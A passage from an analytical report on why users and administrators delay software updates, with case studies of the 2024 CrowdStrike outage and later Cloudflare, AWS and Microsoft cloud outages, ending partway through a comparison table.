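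## Interviews and surveys: why customers delay or refuse updates

Insurers can see which customers patch slowly, but not why. Researchers have asked users and administrators for their reasons, and have sometimes checked the answers against records from the respondents' machines. A pushed update removes some causes of delay, such as forgetting, and overrides others, such as a wish to test the update first. It can't fix a few, such as old software that the customer cannot replace.

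### Users who forget or misunderstand

*Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) studied 37 graduate students at a US university who used Windows 7 and had no formal training in managing computers. Each student filled in a survey, gave an interview and let the researchers copy the update logs from a laptop. By default, Windows 7 downloaded updates, notified the user, and installed them at 3 a.m. if the user had not already done so. If an update needed a restart, the user got a ten-minute warning and could postpone the restart for up to four hours at a time.

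Of the 37 students, 28 were wrong about their settings or about how quickly they installed updates. Fourteen thought Windows only notified them of updates, but it was installing them. Two made the more dangerous mistake of thinking automatic updates were on when they were off.

Twenty-two students said they wanted to install updates by hand at a convenient moment. Eight of them rarely did, and Windows installed the updates for them. Automatic updates work best against this kind of delay, because the user doesn't object to the update.

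Twenty-one students had computers that did not do what they wanted. Twelve were more secure than their owners intended, and nine were less secure. Wash and colleagues conclude that making the settings easier to use might not improve security, since some people would use them to avoid updates.

The default helped more than a count of people suggests. Six of the nine had planned to install updates promptly but left it to Windows, which usually delayed the updates by about a day. The other three had almost no updates installed, because automatic installation was off.

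People also overstate how quickly they update. In *Asking for a Friend*, Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018) showed 2,092 people in the US real update messages from four programs. They asked some when they would install the update and others when they would advise a friend to install it. The researchers compared the answers with records from 517,932 computers that had installed the same updates several years earlier. The median advice to a friend was to update immediately, and the median answer from people asked about themselves was within a week. The median delay on the computers was between one and four weeks.

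In a survey by Talker Research for the company UserTesting, 20% of respondents said they installed updates immediately, 30% said they waited at least a week, and 15% said they waited until they had no choice. The true delays are probably longer.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates*, Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens (2025) showed Windows users a risk score for putting off updates, along with information about the flaws. This significantly increased their stated willingness to update, but here too, people who have just read about a danger may say they will update and then not do it.

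### Users who choose to wait

For *Tales of Software Updates*, Vaniea and Rashidi (2016) collected stories from 307 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each respondent described one experience with an update and then a contrasting one. In 61 of the first stories, the respondent had not installed the update. The most common reason, given by 17 people, was that they were satisfied with their current version. Disruption, distrust of the update, and compatibility problems were each mentioned by 13 people. Only two said they had no time.

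This need not contradict the finding that many students simply never got round to updating, because Vaniea and Rashidi asked for memorable experiences, and someone who forgets an update has no story to tell about it. They also warn that their counts do not show how common each problem is. Interviews and stories help explain why people make deliberate choices, but logs are needed to find unintentional delays.

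Most of the reluctant users were not against updates in general. Respondents delayed or skipped a particular update in 88 stories, and stopped updating a program altogether in only 25. Some waited for other people to find the bugs, which is the strategy that Beattie and colleagues modelled. (Waiting can also protect against a release that attackers have tampered with.)

A pushed update overrides a user's choice to delay or refuse it, and some users respond by turning off automatic updates. One respondent was in the middle of a well-paid task when Windows restarted to install an update. The update took about an hour, the task expired, and the respondent looked up how to disable automatic updates.

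But such anger may not be typical. Slashdot's *New Study Shows Windows 10 Home Edition Users Are Baffled By Updates* (2019) describes a survey of 93 users by researchers at University College London. Of those who had used earlier versions of Windows, 53% found updating Windows 10 easier and 8% harder.

### Administrators who test first

Administrators have stronger reasons to wait, because a bad update can stop a whole organisation from working. In *Keepers of the Machines*, Li, Rogers and colleagues (2019) surveyed 102 administrators in the US and interviewed 17, nearly all of whom had also taken the survey. They recruited participants mainly through social media, including Reddit, and at a professional conference, so the sample probably leans towards administrators who take an interest in their work.

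Of the 98 people who answered the question, 96 had come across faulty updates. Faulty updates could still be rare, because the typical respondent had 11 years of experience, or about 132 monthly rounds of updates. If only 3% of rounds included a faulty update, 98% of people with that much experience would have met at least one. More worryingly, 42 of the 98 reported problems at least every few rounds, although they were relying on memory and the survey did not measure how serious the problems were.

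At least 83 of the 102 administrators tested updates before installing them everywhere. The most common method, which 43 described, was to update a few machines first and wait for complaints. One administrator left updates on unimportant machines for more than a month before installing them more widely. Administrators often updated production servers last, even though these are often the machines that outsiders can reach.

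A vendor's staged rollout can replace some of this testing. It will catch a fault that crashes many customers' machines, but probably not one that affects a program only one customer uses. For example, one administrator could not install the latest Java because suppliers of programs that ran on it were one or two releases behind. An automatic update would have fixed the flaw in the old version but might have broken those programs.

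Uptime is the other main concern. Twelve of the 17 interviewees installed updates outside working hours, and some had to get permission from managers first. One survey respondent expected to be fired for updating without permission. Still, 44 of the 102 survey respondents used automatic updates for at least some of their software, so many administrators accept them where they consider the risk low.

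### Delays in a health service

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studied an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its 1,500 servers. The two organisations met every two weeks and kept a log of their patching tasks. The researchers analysed the log entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 meetings, which gave them better evidence than people's memories.

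The agency's policy was to install patches within four weeks of release. Of the 189 completed tasks that the researchers could judge, 132 (70%) ran late. Staff probably logged problems more often than routine work, so the share of all patches that were late was probably lower.

The researchers found 417 instances of nine kinds of reason for delay, typically about three per late task. Poor coordination between teams, hospitals and vendors accounted for 24.9% of the instances, and waiting for information or other input from somebody accounted for 16.8%. Coordination problems affected almost four out of five late tasks. Technical faults also caused delays, but much of the time was spent waiting for other people.

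Fifty-four percent of the delays happened at the installation stage, often because hospitals had to agree to an interruption. At one point the contractor was spending 15 to 20 hours a month rescheduling patches that had missed their usual slots.

Pushed updates would eliminate many of these negotiations, but the hospitals had good reason to object to restarts, because they needed the servers to treat patients. The agency's staff reduced the problem by running services on backup servers while the main ones restarted. Organisations with backup servers could accept pushed updates with much less risk, and hotpatches would help those without them.

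### Machines that pushed updates cannot reach

Some of the agency's critical medical services ran on old software that was incompatible with new patches. Staff could upgrade it, retire it or pay the vendor for extended support, but all three were expensive or risky. Replacing old versions of Internet Explorer on some servers should have taken a week but took 11 months, partly because someone had to approve a price quote. Automatic updates would not have removed the need for that approval. Moving to hosted software would remove the old servers, but an organisation that struggles to upgrade a program will probably struggle to move it too.

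Poor connections cause similar trouble. The log records a country server being patched by USB drive. Updates there were too slow to finish in the agreed period, and a two-week task took nearly seven months. Home users have this problem too. Some of Vaniea and Rashidi's respondents had satellite connections with data limits and went to a library or a McDonald's to download updates. Others had to delete apps and photos from their phones to make room.

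### Features bundled with security fixes

Many updates combine security fixes with new features, and critics object that this teaches people to block both. The best-known evidence comes from interviews with the same 37 students, described in *Betrayed by Updates* (Vaniea, Rader and Wash, 2014). Version 11 of Apple's music program iTunes removed a familiar sidebar, which annoyed several students so much that they refused later updates. According to Vaniea and Rashidi, 8 of the 24 iTunes users stopped updating the program, although the later updates did not change the design again.

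None of the students thought of iTunes as a security risk, but it displayed web pages in its store and could have the same kinds of flaws as a browser. Apple had fixed 163 flaws in the version just before the redesign.

Eight people are too few to show how common this reaction is, and the researchers relied on what the students told them. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it may do more harm when updates are automatic. Turning off automatic updates makes a user miss every later fix, while declining a single update does not. Suppose 90% of users have automatic updates on, and a redesign each year leads 3% of those who still have them on to turn them off for good. After five years, about 77% of users would still have them on.

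Vaniea and colleagues suggest releasing security fixes separately, and Li and colleagues recommend the same for administrators. Demand for this is clear, since 97 of the 102 administrators regularly installed security updates but only 63 regularly installed other kinds. One explained that "new features mean new problems".

Redmiles and colleagues also found that computers installed Flash updates faster when the message mentioned only security, with odds 3.3 to 4.5 times as high. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six Flash messages mentioned only security, and both were among the oldest. People in the survey did not respond to the difference, so a vendor that tested its wording only by survey would have missed the effect.

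Separating security updates from feature updates has two drawbacks. Vaniea and colleagues point out that most users cannot tell security updates from other updates, so they may keep refusing both unless they look clearly different. The vendor also has more work, because it must fix old versions for people who decline the new features. If a program gets new features every month and users may stay on any version from the past year, the vendor has to prepare and test each fix for 12 versions. Chrome's eight-week channel for companies is a reasonable compromise, since it lets them put off new features without leaving Google dozens of versions to maintain.

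### The default under EU law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes automatic security updates a legal default for many products. Where applicable, products must install them within "an appropriate timeframe" unless the user opts out. The opt-out must be clear and easy to use, and the manufacturer must explain it in the instructions. Products must also notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation temporarily. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from feature updates, as Vaniea and colleagues proposed.

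The act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. It covers a hosted service only if the manufacturer is responsible for the service and a product needs it to perform one of the product's functions. The act excludes medical devices and motor vehicles because they have their own rules.

The words "where applicable" narrow the duty on automatic updates considerably. Manufacturers apply the duty on the basis of a risk assessment, and the act's preamble exempts products for which users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. The rule will therefore help home users most and organisations like the Australian health agency much less.

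The act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but as adopted, its main requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt from these requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but they do not yet have to turn on automatic updates.

An easy opt-out is hard to reconcile with August, Dao and Kim's proposal to charge customers for the right to refuse updates, but it may do little harm if the people who use it keep updating by hand. Three of the students in Wash and colleagues' study had switched from automatic installation to notifications because they disliked forced restarts. All three still installed their updates, though more slowly.

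## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Most of the administrators in Li and colleagues' survey tried updates on a few machines before installing them everywhere, but they can only do this if they control when updates are installed. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to its customers' Windows computers without trying it on a small group first. Warren (2024) reports in *Microsoft’s new Windows Resiliency Initiative aims to avoid another CrowdStrike incident* that 8.5 million PCs and servers crashed. Computers failed at airlines, banks, hospitals, stock markets and emergency services in what the trade publication CIO Dive calls the largest IT outage in history.

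The file was a content update rather than a patch. But CrowdStrike pushed it to customers by default and on its own schedule, much as other vendors push patches, and a faulty patch could do the same kind of damage.

### Why the sensor ran in the kernel

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a *sensor* on each machine it protects. The sensor monitors what other programs do, such as starting processes or changing files, and compares this with known patterns of attacker behaviour. If it finds a match, it can raise an alert or stop the program.

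Part of the sensor runs in the *kernel*, the core of Windows, which controls the memory, the hardware and every other program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this lets the sensor see activity across the whole system and immediately block a malicious program or file. It adds that Windows loads the sensor's kernel driver early in startup, so the sensor is already running when malicious software tries to start. Sophos, a competitor, also uses kernel drivers and describes this as normal for security companies.

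The disadvantage is that mistakes in the kernel are much more serious. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it has no access to and keeps running, but if a kernel driver does the same, Windows stops the whole computer because the kernel itself may be corrupted.

CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. New versions of the program go through a long series of tests that ends with Microsoft's certification for drivers, and customers could decide when to install them. Content files add detection rules between versions. CrowdStrike sends these files out several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024), and customers did not have the same choice about when to install them.

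CrowdStrike wanted new rules to reach every machine quickly, and it considered the files that carry them much less risky than a new version of the software because they contain settings and no program code. But a bad file can also crash a kernel driver. The certification did not protect against this because its tests used the content files current at the time and could not show how the driver would handle files written later.

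### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. It included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. The template works like a form with numbered fields, and an engineer writes a detection rule by entering a pattern in each field. When a program on the customer's machine creates a named pipe, the sensor collects a value for each field and compares it with the pattern.

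The template definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months, because every early rule had a *wildcard* in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

The fault got through several checks for this reason:

1. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field.
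2. The template then passed a stress test on a range of systems, using a rule that would match any value.
3. CrowdStrike released several rules based on the template, and they worked on customers' machines.
4. On 19 July it added two more rules, to detect named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use. One of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
5. A program called the Content Validator checked the new rules against the definition of the template. Since the definition listed 21 fields, the rules passed.

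The sensor keeps a list of the memory addresses of its 20 values. To apply the new rule, it tried to read a 21st address and got whatever number came next in memory. It checked only that the number was not zero, treated it as an address and tried to read from it. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, that address had no valid memory, so Windows stopped the computer.

The software would not have crashed if it had checked that the position was within the list before reading from it. Programmers have known about this precaution for decades, and CrowdStrike added it six days after the crash. The table shows the six weak points CrowdStrike identified and what it did about them.

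| Weak point | Change |
|---|---|
| The template listed 21 fields, but the sensor supplied 20 values | CrowdStrike's build tools check that the numbers match, and the sensor supplies the 21st value |
| The sensor did not check the length of the list | The sensor checks it before reading |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field |
| The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
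| CrowdStrike relied on a test of the first rule for each template | CrowdStrike tests every new rule |
| New rules went to all customers at once | New rules go to successively larger groups, with a pause after each to look for problems |

Most of these changes address the particular mistake CrowdStrike made. The staged rollout is the most valuable because it would also limit damage from mistakes nobody has thought of.

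### From release to repair

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a corrected one at 05:27, a fast response by most standards. But if the file crashed 8.5 million machines in those 78 minutes, it reached an average of about 109,000 per minute. At that rate, stopping it after ten minutes would have spared about 7.4 million machines.

The file could crash only Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later and were online during the 78 minutes. Version 7.11 was five months old by then, so customers who stayed a release or two behind for safety probably had it. Macs and Linux machines do not use this file, so companies with a mixture of systems still had some working computers. The 78 minutes began just after midnight in New York, when many office computers would have been off, but early on Friday afternoon in Sydney. Servers run day and night, so the hour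 did not protect them.

Correcting the file did not by itself fix machines that had already crashed. When a machine restarted, Windows loaded the driver early, the driver read the same file, and the machine could crash again before it downloaded the corrected version. DHInsights, a health technology publication, says that computers could not restart for several hours and that many also needed manual repairs. To repair a machine manually, someone had to delete the file in a recovery mode, and they usually needed a recovery key first if the disk was encrypted.

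These steps are not difficult on one machine, but Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, had 45,000 crashed computers, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing them all would take 11,250 hours, or more than 11 days for 100 technicians working ten hours a day.

By the evening of 29 July, nearly 11 days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. CrowdStrike says the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery may have been complete. But the percentage includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show how many of the crashed machines had recovered. If a quarter of all sensors had gone down, a 1% overall shortfall could mean that 4% of the crashed machines were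 still offline.

### Losses, insured and uninsured

CIO Dive puts the losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at more than $5 billion. DHInsights gives a range of $5 billion to $10 billion for the same companies, and close to $2 billion for health care. The Fortune 500 and health care figures can't be added because some Fortune 500 companies are in health care, and they leave out most smaller firms and companies outside the United States. Dividing $5 billion by all 8.5 million affected machines gives about $590 per machine, but the true average was probably higher because the $5 billion excludes losses at companies outside the Fortune 500.

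These are rough estimates, and the top of the range is twice the bottom. Insurers' share of the loss is also hard to establish. In July 2026, two years after the outage, a cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

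The effect on hospitals is better documented. DHInsights reports that a University of California San Diego study in *JAMA Network Open* found measurable disruption at a large proportion of US hospitals. Healthcare Brew gives the number as 759. This count does not measure harm to patients, since it could include both a hospital that lost a minor service for an hour and one that lost its medical records for a day. At Mass General Brigham, staff kept notes on paper and later had to rush to update the electronic records.

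### Delta against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, far more than any other US airline, and the disruption affected 1.4 million passengers, according to 2LT International News. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says that Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, but the cancellations saved it $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo.

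CrowdStrike and Delta disagree about why Delta took so long to recover. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's old computer systems and say Delta refused help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike says its chief executive personally contacted Delta's to offer help and got no reply (Fortune, 2024). Delta's chief executive says that CrowdStrike offered only free consulting advice and that Delta depended on Windows more than other airlines did (Fortune, 2024).

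Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, accusing it of gross negligence for releasing the update without proper testing or a staged rollout. Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass. That claim matters for pushed updates in general because it raises the question of what a customer has agreed to let the vendor install. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement gave it permission to update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*.

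In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue both accusations, as Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported. The judge noted Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. The court decided only that Delta had a case to argue and made no finding against CrowdStrike. But CrowdStrike's own account of the fault makes Delta's argument about testing hard to dismiss.

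Reports differ on how much of the lawsuit survived. Transportation Today says the judge threw out the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive practices, while ch-aviation says all the claims went ahead except two that Delta had withdrawn. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of a company filing made after August 2025, says only that the judge granted its motion to dismiss in part. The two sides were then in discovery, when they exchange evidence before a trial.

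Passengers are suing Delta over refunds, and the US transport department investigated why the airline recovered more slowly than others. The department closed that investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court either to find Delta's case weak or to limit damages to a few million dollars. If the limit were $5 million, Delta could recover only 1% of its net loss. A vendor that pays so little of the cost of a faulty update has less reason to test updates carefully, although it can still lose customers.

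### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike now lets customers choose where and when they receive new detection rules. A customer can stage its own rollout, for example by sending new rules to a few spare machines first and to the rest some hours later. But delaying rules also brings back the problem that pushed updates are supposed to solve. A company that tests every rule for a week before deploying it is better protected from another faulty file, but during that week its sensors may miss new attack methods that CrowdStrike already knows how to detect.

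Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss the lessons of the outage, as its *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes. It announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative that November. According to CIO Dive, Microsoft said it would require vendors of security programs to release all their updates gradually. In Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), CrowdStrike says it has met all the standards in the new version of Microsoft's programme for security vendors.

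Microsoft also worked on quick machine recovery, a feature that might repair crashed computers without a technician in a similar outage. In 2025 Microsoft was preparing to release the feature generally and to give administrators full control over it, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. It would be most useful to organisations with thousands of identical crashed machines, if their administrators have left it on and Microsoft quickly publishes a suitable repair.

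The most ambitious change is to move security software out of the kernel and into *user mode*, where ordinary programs run. If a sensor crashes there, Windows can restart it while the computer keeps running. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive that the outage would probably have been much less severe if Falcon had run in user mode.

The security experts CIO Dive interviewed in March 2026 also saw problems with the move:

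- A kernel driver can stop a new process before it does anything. In user mode, a security program traditionally hears of the process only after it has started, which may be too late.
- Malicious software in user mode has the same powers as the security program and may be able to shut it down.
- Getting information from Windows takes longer in user mode, and customers might switch off protection that slows their computers.

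CIO Dive wrote at the time that customers might have to wait years for results. But on 17 November 2026 Microsoft made its *Windows endpoint security platform* generally available on Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the platform lets a security program in user mode get information from Windows about files, processes and settings, and block suspicious activity. That should help with the first of the experts' concerns, though independent tests are needed to show how well it works. Windows also has ways to recover if a program or rule that uses the platform causes problems during startup.

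The platform will protect customers only once security products use it. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release such products by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike plans to follow with Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Microsoft's own Defender will reach only a preview version in that quarter. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests that the kernel driver will stay. Anscombe thinks some security software will most likely stay in the kernel while other programs run in user mode. A bad content file could therefore still crash a whole computer if a kernel driver reads it.

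Moving security code out of the kernel would limit the damage from a mistake, whichever company made it. CrowdStrike's rivals also run drivers in the kernel, and even a careful company will occasionally make a mistake there. Some critics doubt that the kernel was the real problem. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* relays the view of a commentator named Roth that one decision by CrowdStrike caused the outage and that Microsoft is using the outage to promote its own position. Some suspicion is reasonable, because Microsoft sells a competing product.

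### Central pushing and the lack of stages

The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence against pushing updates to all machines at once, but much weaker evidence against letting vendors push updates. The faulty file would have crashed almost any up-to-date Windows sensor that received it, so sending it to 100 machines first should have exposed the problem. Those machines could not have sent crash reports, but CrowdStrike can count the sensors that are online, and it would have seen nearly all 100 go offline.

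Waiting an hour after that first group would have delayed the new rules by an hour for most customers. Suppose that Falcon had been pushing rules for about ten years and that this one outage cost $5 billion, or $500 million for each of those years. At-Bay's average ransomware claim in 2025 was $508,000, so to justify the lack of stages, getting new rules an hour earlier would have had to prevent about 1,000 attacks of that size every year. Attacks on very large companies cost more, so the real number might be several times smaller, but that would still be a lot to expect from one hour.

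Pushing updates centrally did make the outage possible, however. An administrator who installs a bad file can stop computers at only one organisation, whereas CrowdStrike's update stopped 8.5 million around the world in 78 minutes. A staged rollout greatly reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some faults are too rare to show up in the early groups and a vendor in a hurry may skip the stages. CrowdStrike already had a careful process for new versions of its program but exempted data files from it. Customers should therefore ask their vendors whether anything they send can reach every machine at once.

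One outage is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. If Falcon had received three content updates a day for ten years, one disaster in about 11,000 updates would be an excellent record per update, but still one disaster per decade. At 95% confidence, one failure in ten years is compatible with a true rate of anything from once every two years to once every 400. Even that range may be too pessimistic for the industry as a whole, because people chose to study CrowdStrike after it failed. A fair estimate would also count the years in which other vendors pushed updates without a disaster.

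## Outages at cloud and network providers

CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers. A bad change at a cloud or network provider instead stops a service that customers connect to, and the provider has to repair it. Large providers publish detailed reports of what went wrong.

### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare had been running an edge rule against the React flaw since 2 December. Its firewall loads the data in a web request into memory before inspecting it. According to Cloudflare (2025), the firewall held up to 128 kilobytes, while Next.js accepts 1 megabyte by default. An attacker could presumably have hidden the harmful part of a request beyond the first 128 kilobytes, so Cloudflare began raising the limit to 1 megabyte.

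Engineers rolled this change out gradually, and it did no damage. Along the way they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the higher limit. Nobody needed the tool just then and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off. They did this through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds and has no stages. The failure then went as follows:

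1. The testing tool was a firewall rule whose action was to run a second set of rules. Engineers disabled it with a *kill switch*, a mechanism for quickly turning off a rule that misbehaves. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before.
2. The program that handles traffic correctly skipped the rule, so the second set of rules never ran and produced no results.
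3. A later step in the program looked for those results anyway. Since they did not exist, the program failed and returned an error instead of the web page.

The mistake had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare was already moving customers to a newer version of the program, written in a language that prevents this kind of error, and the newer version kept working.

Cloudflare sent out the setting at 08:47 UTC, and it reached the whole network within about a minute. After automated alerts, the company declared an incident at 08:50, reversed the change at 09:11 and restored service at 09:12. For those 25 minutes, nearly every request failed at sites that were on the older program and used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Sites that did not use the managed rules, a form of central protection, stayed online.

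A very short staged rollout would probably have been enough to limit the outage. If Cloudflare had sent the setting to 1% of its servers and waited five minutes, engineers would have seen the errors before the setting reached the rest, because the alerts came three minutes after the change. About 0.28% of traffic would have failed instead of 28%. The React flaw had already been public for two days, so five more minutes would have been a small delay.

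The outage was indirectly linked to the React flaw. The protective change went well, but housekeeping around it caused the outage. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing similar outages, mentions needing to get ahead of attackers. But the company sent all its settings, urgent or not, through the same system, so hurry cannot fully explain the outage. CrowdStrike had made a similar exception for its data files.

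### Three longer outages

Cloudflare had also had an outage less than three weeks earlier, on November 18, 2025. A change to database permissions caused the database to return duplicate entries for a file used to detect bots, the automated programs that visit websites (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The file normally listed about 60 characteristics of web requests, and the program that read it could handle 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the program failed.

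Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, but every five minutes the database produced a new version of the file, which went to the whole network. The gradual introduction made the fault harder to find, because the file was sometimes built on a part of the database that had the change and sometimes on a part that did not. The network therefore repeatedly recovered and failed again, and staff suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time and added to the suspicion.

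Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare's later plan gives the length of the failure as about two hours and ten minutes. After the outage, the company told hundreds of customers that it would stop single updates from causing widespread damage, but it had not finished the work by 5 December.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage of October 2025 to the automatic upkeep of address records, not to an update. The records were for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. One program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of another program put the lists into effect. One copy was running unusually slowly and overwrote a new list with a much older one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated lists at the time,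 then deleted the old list that was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no address, and engineers had to repair the record by hand.

Amazon's engineers restored the DynamoDB database in less than three hours, but the outage lasted about fourteen and a half. Amazon's system for renting out virtual machines relies on DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers. When the database came back, that system had so many servers to check that the checks expired before it could finish them, and each failure added more work. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not reliably start new ones. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

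Microsoft had a similar problem on a larger scale on 12 and 13 November 2026. It first said that a network change had exposed a fault from an earlier capacity upgrade, as quoted in Ayobami's *Global outage* (2026). The preliminary report two days later instead attributed the outage to a Windows fix, installed in July, that was made for Microsoft's *gateway servers*, through which users reach Exchange Online and many other services. The fix had passed its load tests and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the tests used less powerful machines, while the defect made newer machines with many processor cores seize up under heavy load.

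About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's systems automatically moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, onto the same gateways. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was also out of service. At the peak of US business hours, some servers stopped responding, and their traffic moved to other servers, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

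The failures accelerate because each lost server adds to the load on the rest. If total traffic stays the same and 14% of servers are missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual. With half missing, each carries double, and with 80% missing, five times as much. The first servers to restart also face a heavy load, because everyone who has been waiting tries to connect to them. Kentik's traffic data, described in CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, also indicate that automatic failover overloaded working servers and that repeated connection attempts made recovery harder.

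Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company's normal rollback tools could not quickly revert the change, which was several months old (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour and brought servers back in batches. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which follows Microsoft's final report.

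Microsoft's final report (2026) again changed some details. It attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance rather than the unrelated fault named in the preliminary report. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), the final report also corrected the early assurance that no email had been lost, since some messages never reached their recipients. Explanations given in the first days of an outage deserve some caution.

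This outage weakens the case for staged rollouts, because the defect appeared only under a particular combination of hardware and load. More realistic load tests might have found it, but a longer pause between stages would have helped only if it happened to include a day like 12 November.

### Was the rush to fix flaws to blame?

Several other large organisations had failures within days of Microsoft's. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) among them. A router problem at an FAA site in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. Some of United's apps for pilots were down for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights. The NSA lost a classified internal network, and officials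 gave no cause.

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said authorities believed the outages happened because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws in the preceding months, so administrators had more to patch. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, added that firms were under pressure to deploy fixes without fully understanding their effects. His concern is plausible, but his company would benefit if firms did more testing.

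A company may have more outages because it makes more changes or because it rushes them. If one change in 100,000 causes a serious outage, a company that makes twice as many changes can expect twice as many outages, even if it tests each change as carefully as before. Rushing would add to this by making each change more likely to fail. Slowing down would reduce the failures caused by rushing, but it would reduce the number of changes only by leaving flaws open for longer.

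The companies' own explanations give little support to either. The FAA, United, Apple and Microsoft all cited technical problems, and in Deutscher's account none of them blamed a security patch. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the technology company L3Harris attributed the FAA failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused its outage. The defect behind it came from a fix, but it is unclear whether that fix repaired a security flaw, and any hurry over it would have been in July. Planned maintenance often includes patching, so more patching could have contributed to the shortage of servers, but this is conjecture.

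The cluster itself, reported in *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026), is also weak evidence. Suppose outages big enough to make the national news happen at random, once every two days on average. If a year is divided into six-day periods, the chance that at least one contains eight or more outages is about 50%. If such outages happen only once every four days on average, the chance is about 1%. The cluster could therefore be unremarkable or very surprising, depending on the base rate, which nobody quoted in these reports provides. Journalists also look harder for outages just after a big one.

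The year's largest cloud outages, as listed by Haranas, had a wide range of causes. In February 2026, a Cloudflare job meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. In March, drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In October, a cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data centre in London, and a wrongly configured controller delayed its restoration. The table compares the software and power failures.

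| Outage | Cause | Duration | Reach | Security fix involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Address automation deleted a record in use | 14.5 hours | Most services in Northern Virginia | No |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Oversized bot-detection file | About 3 hours, nearly 6 for full recovery | Most core traffic | No, but the file was a security content update |
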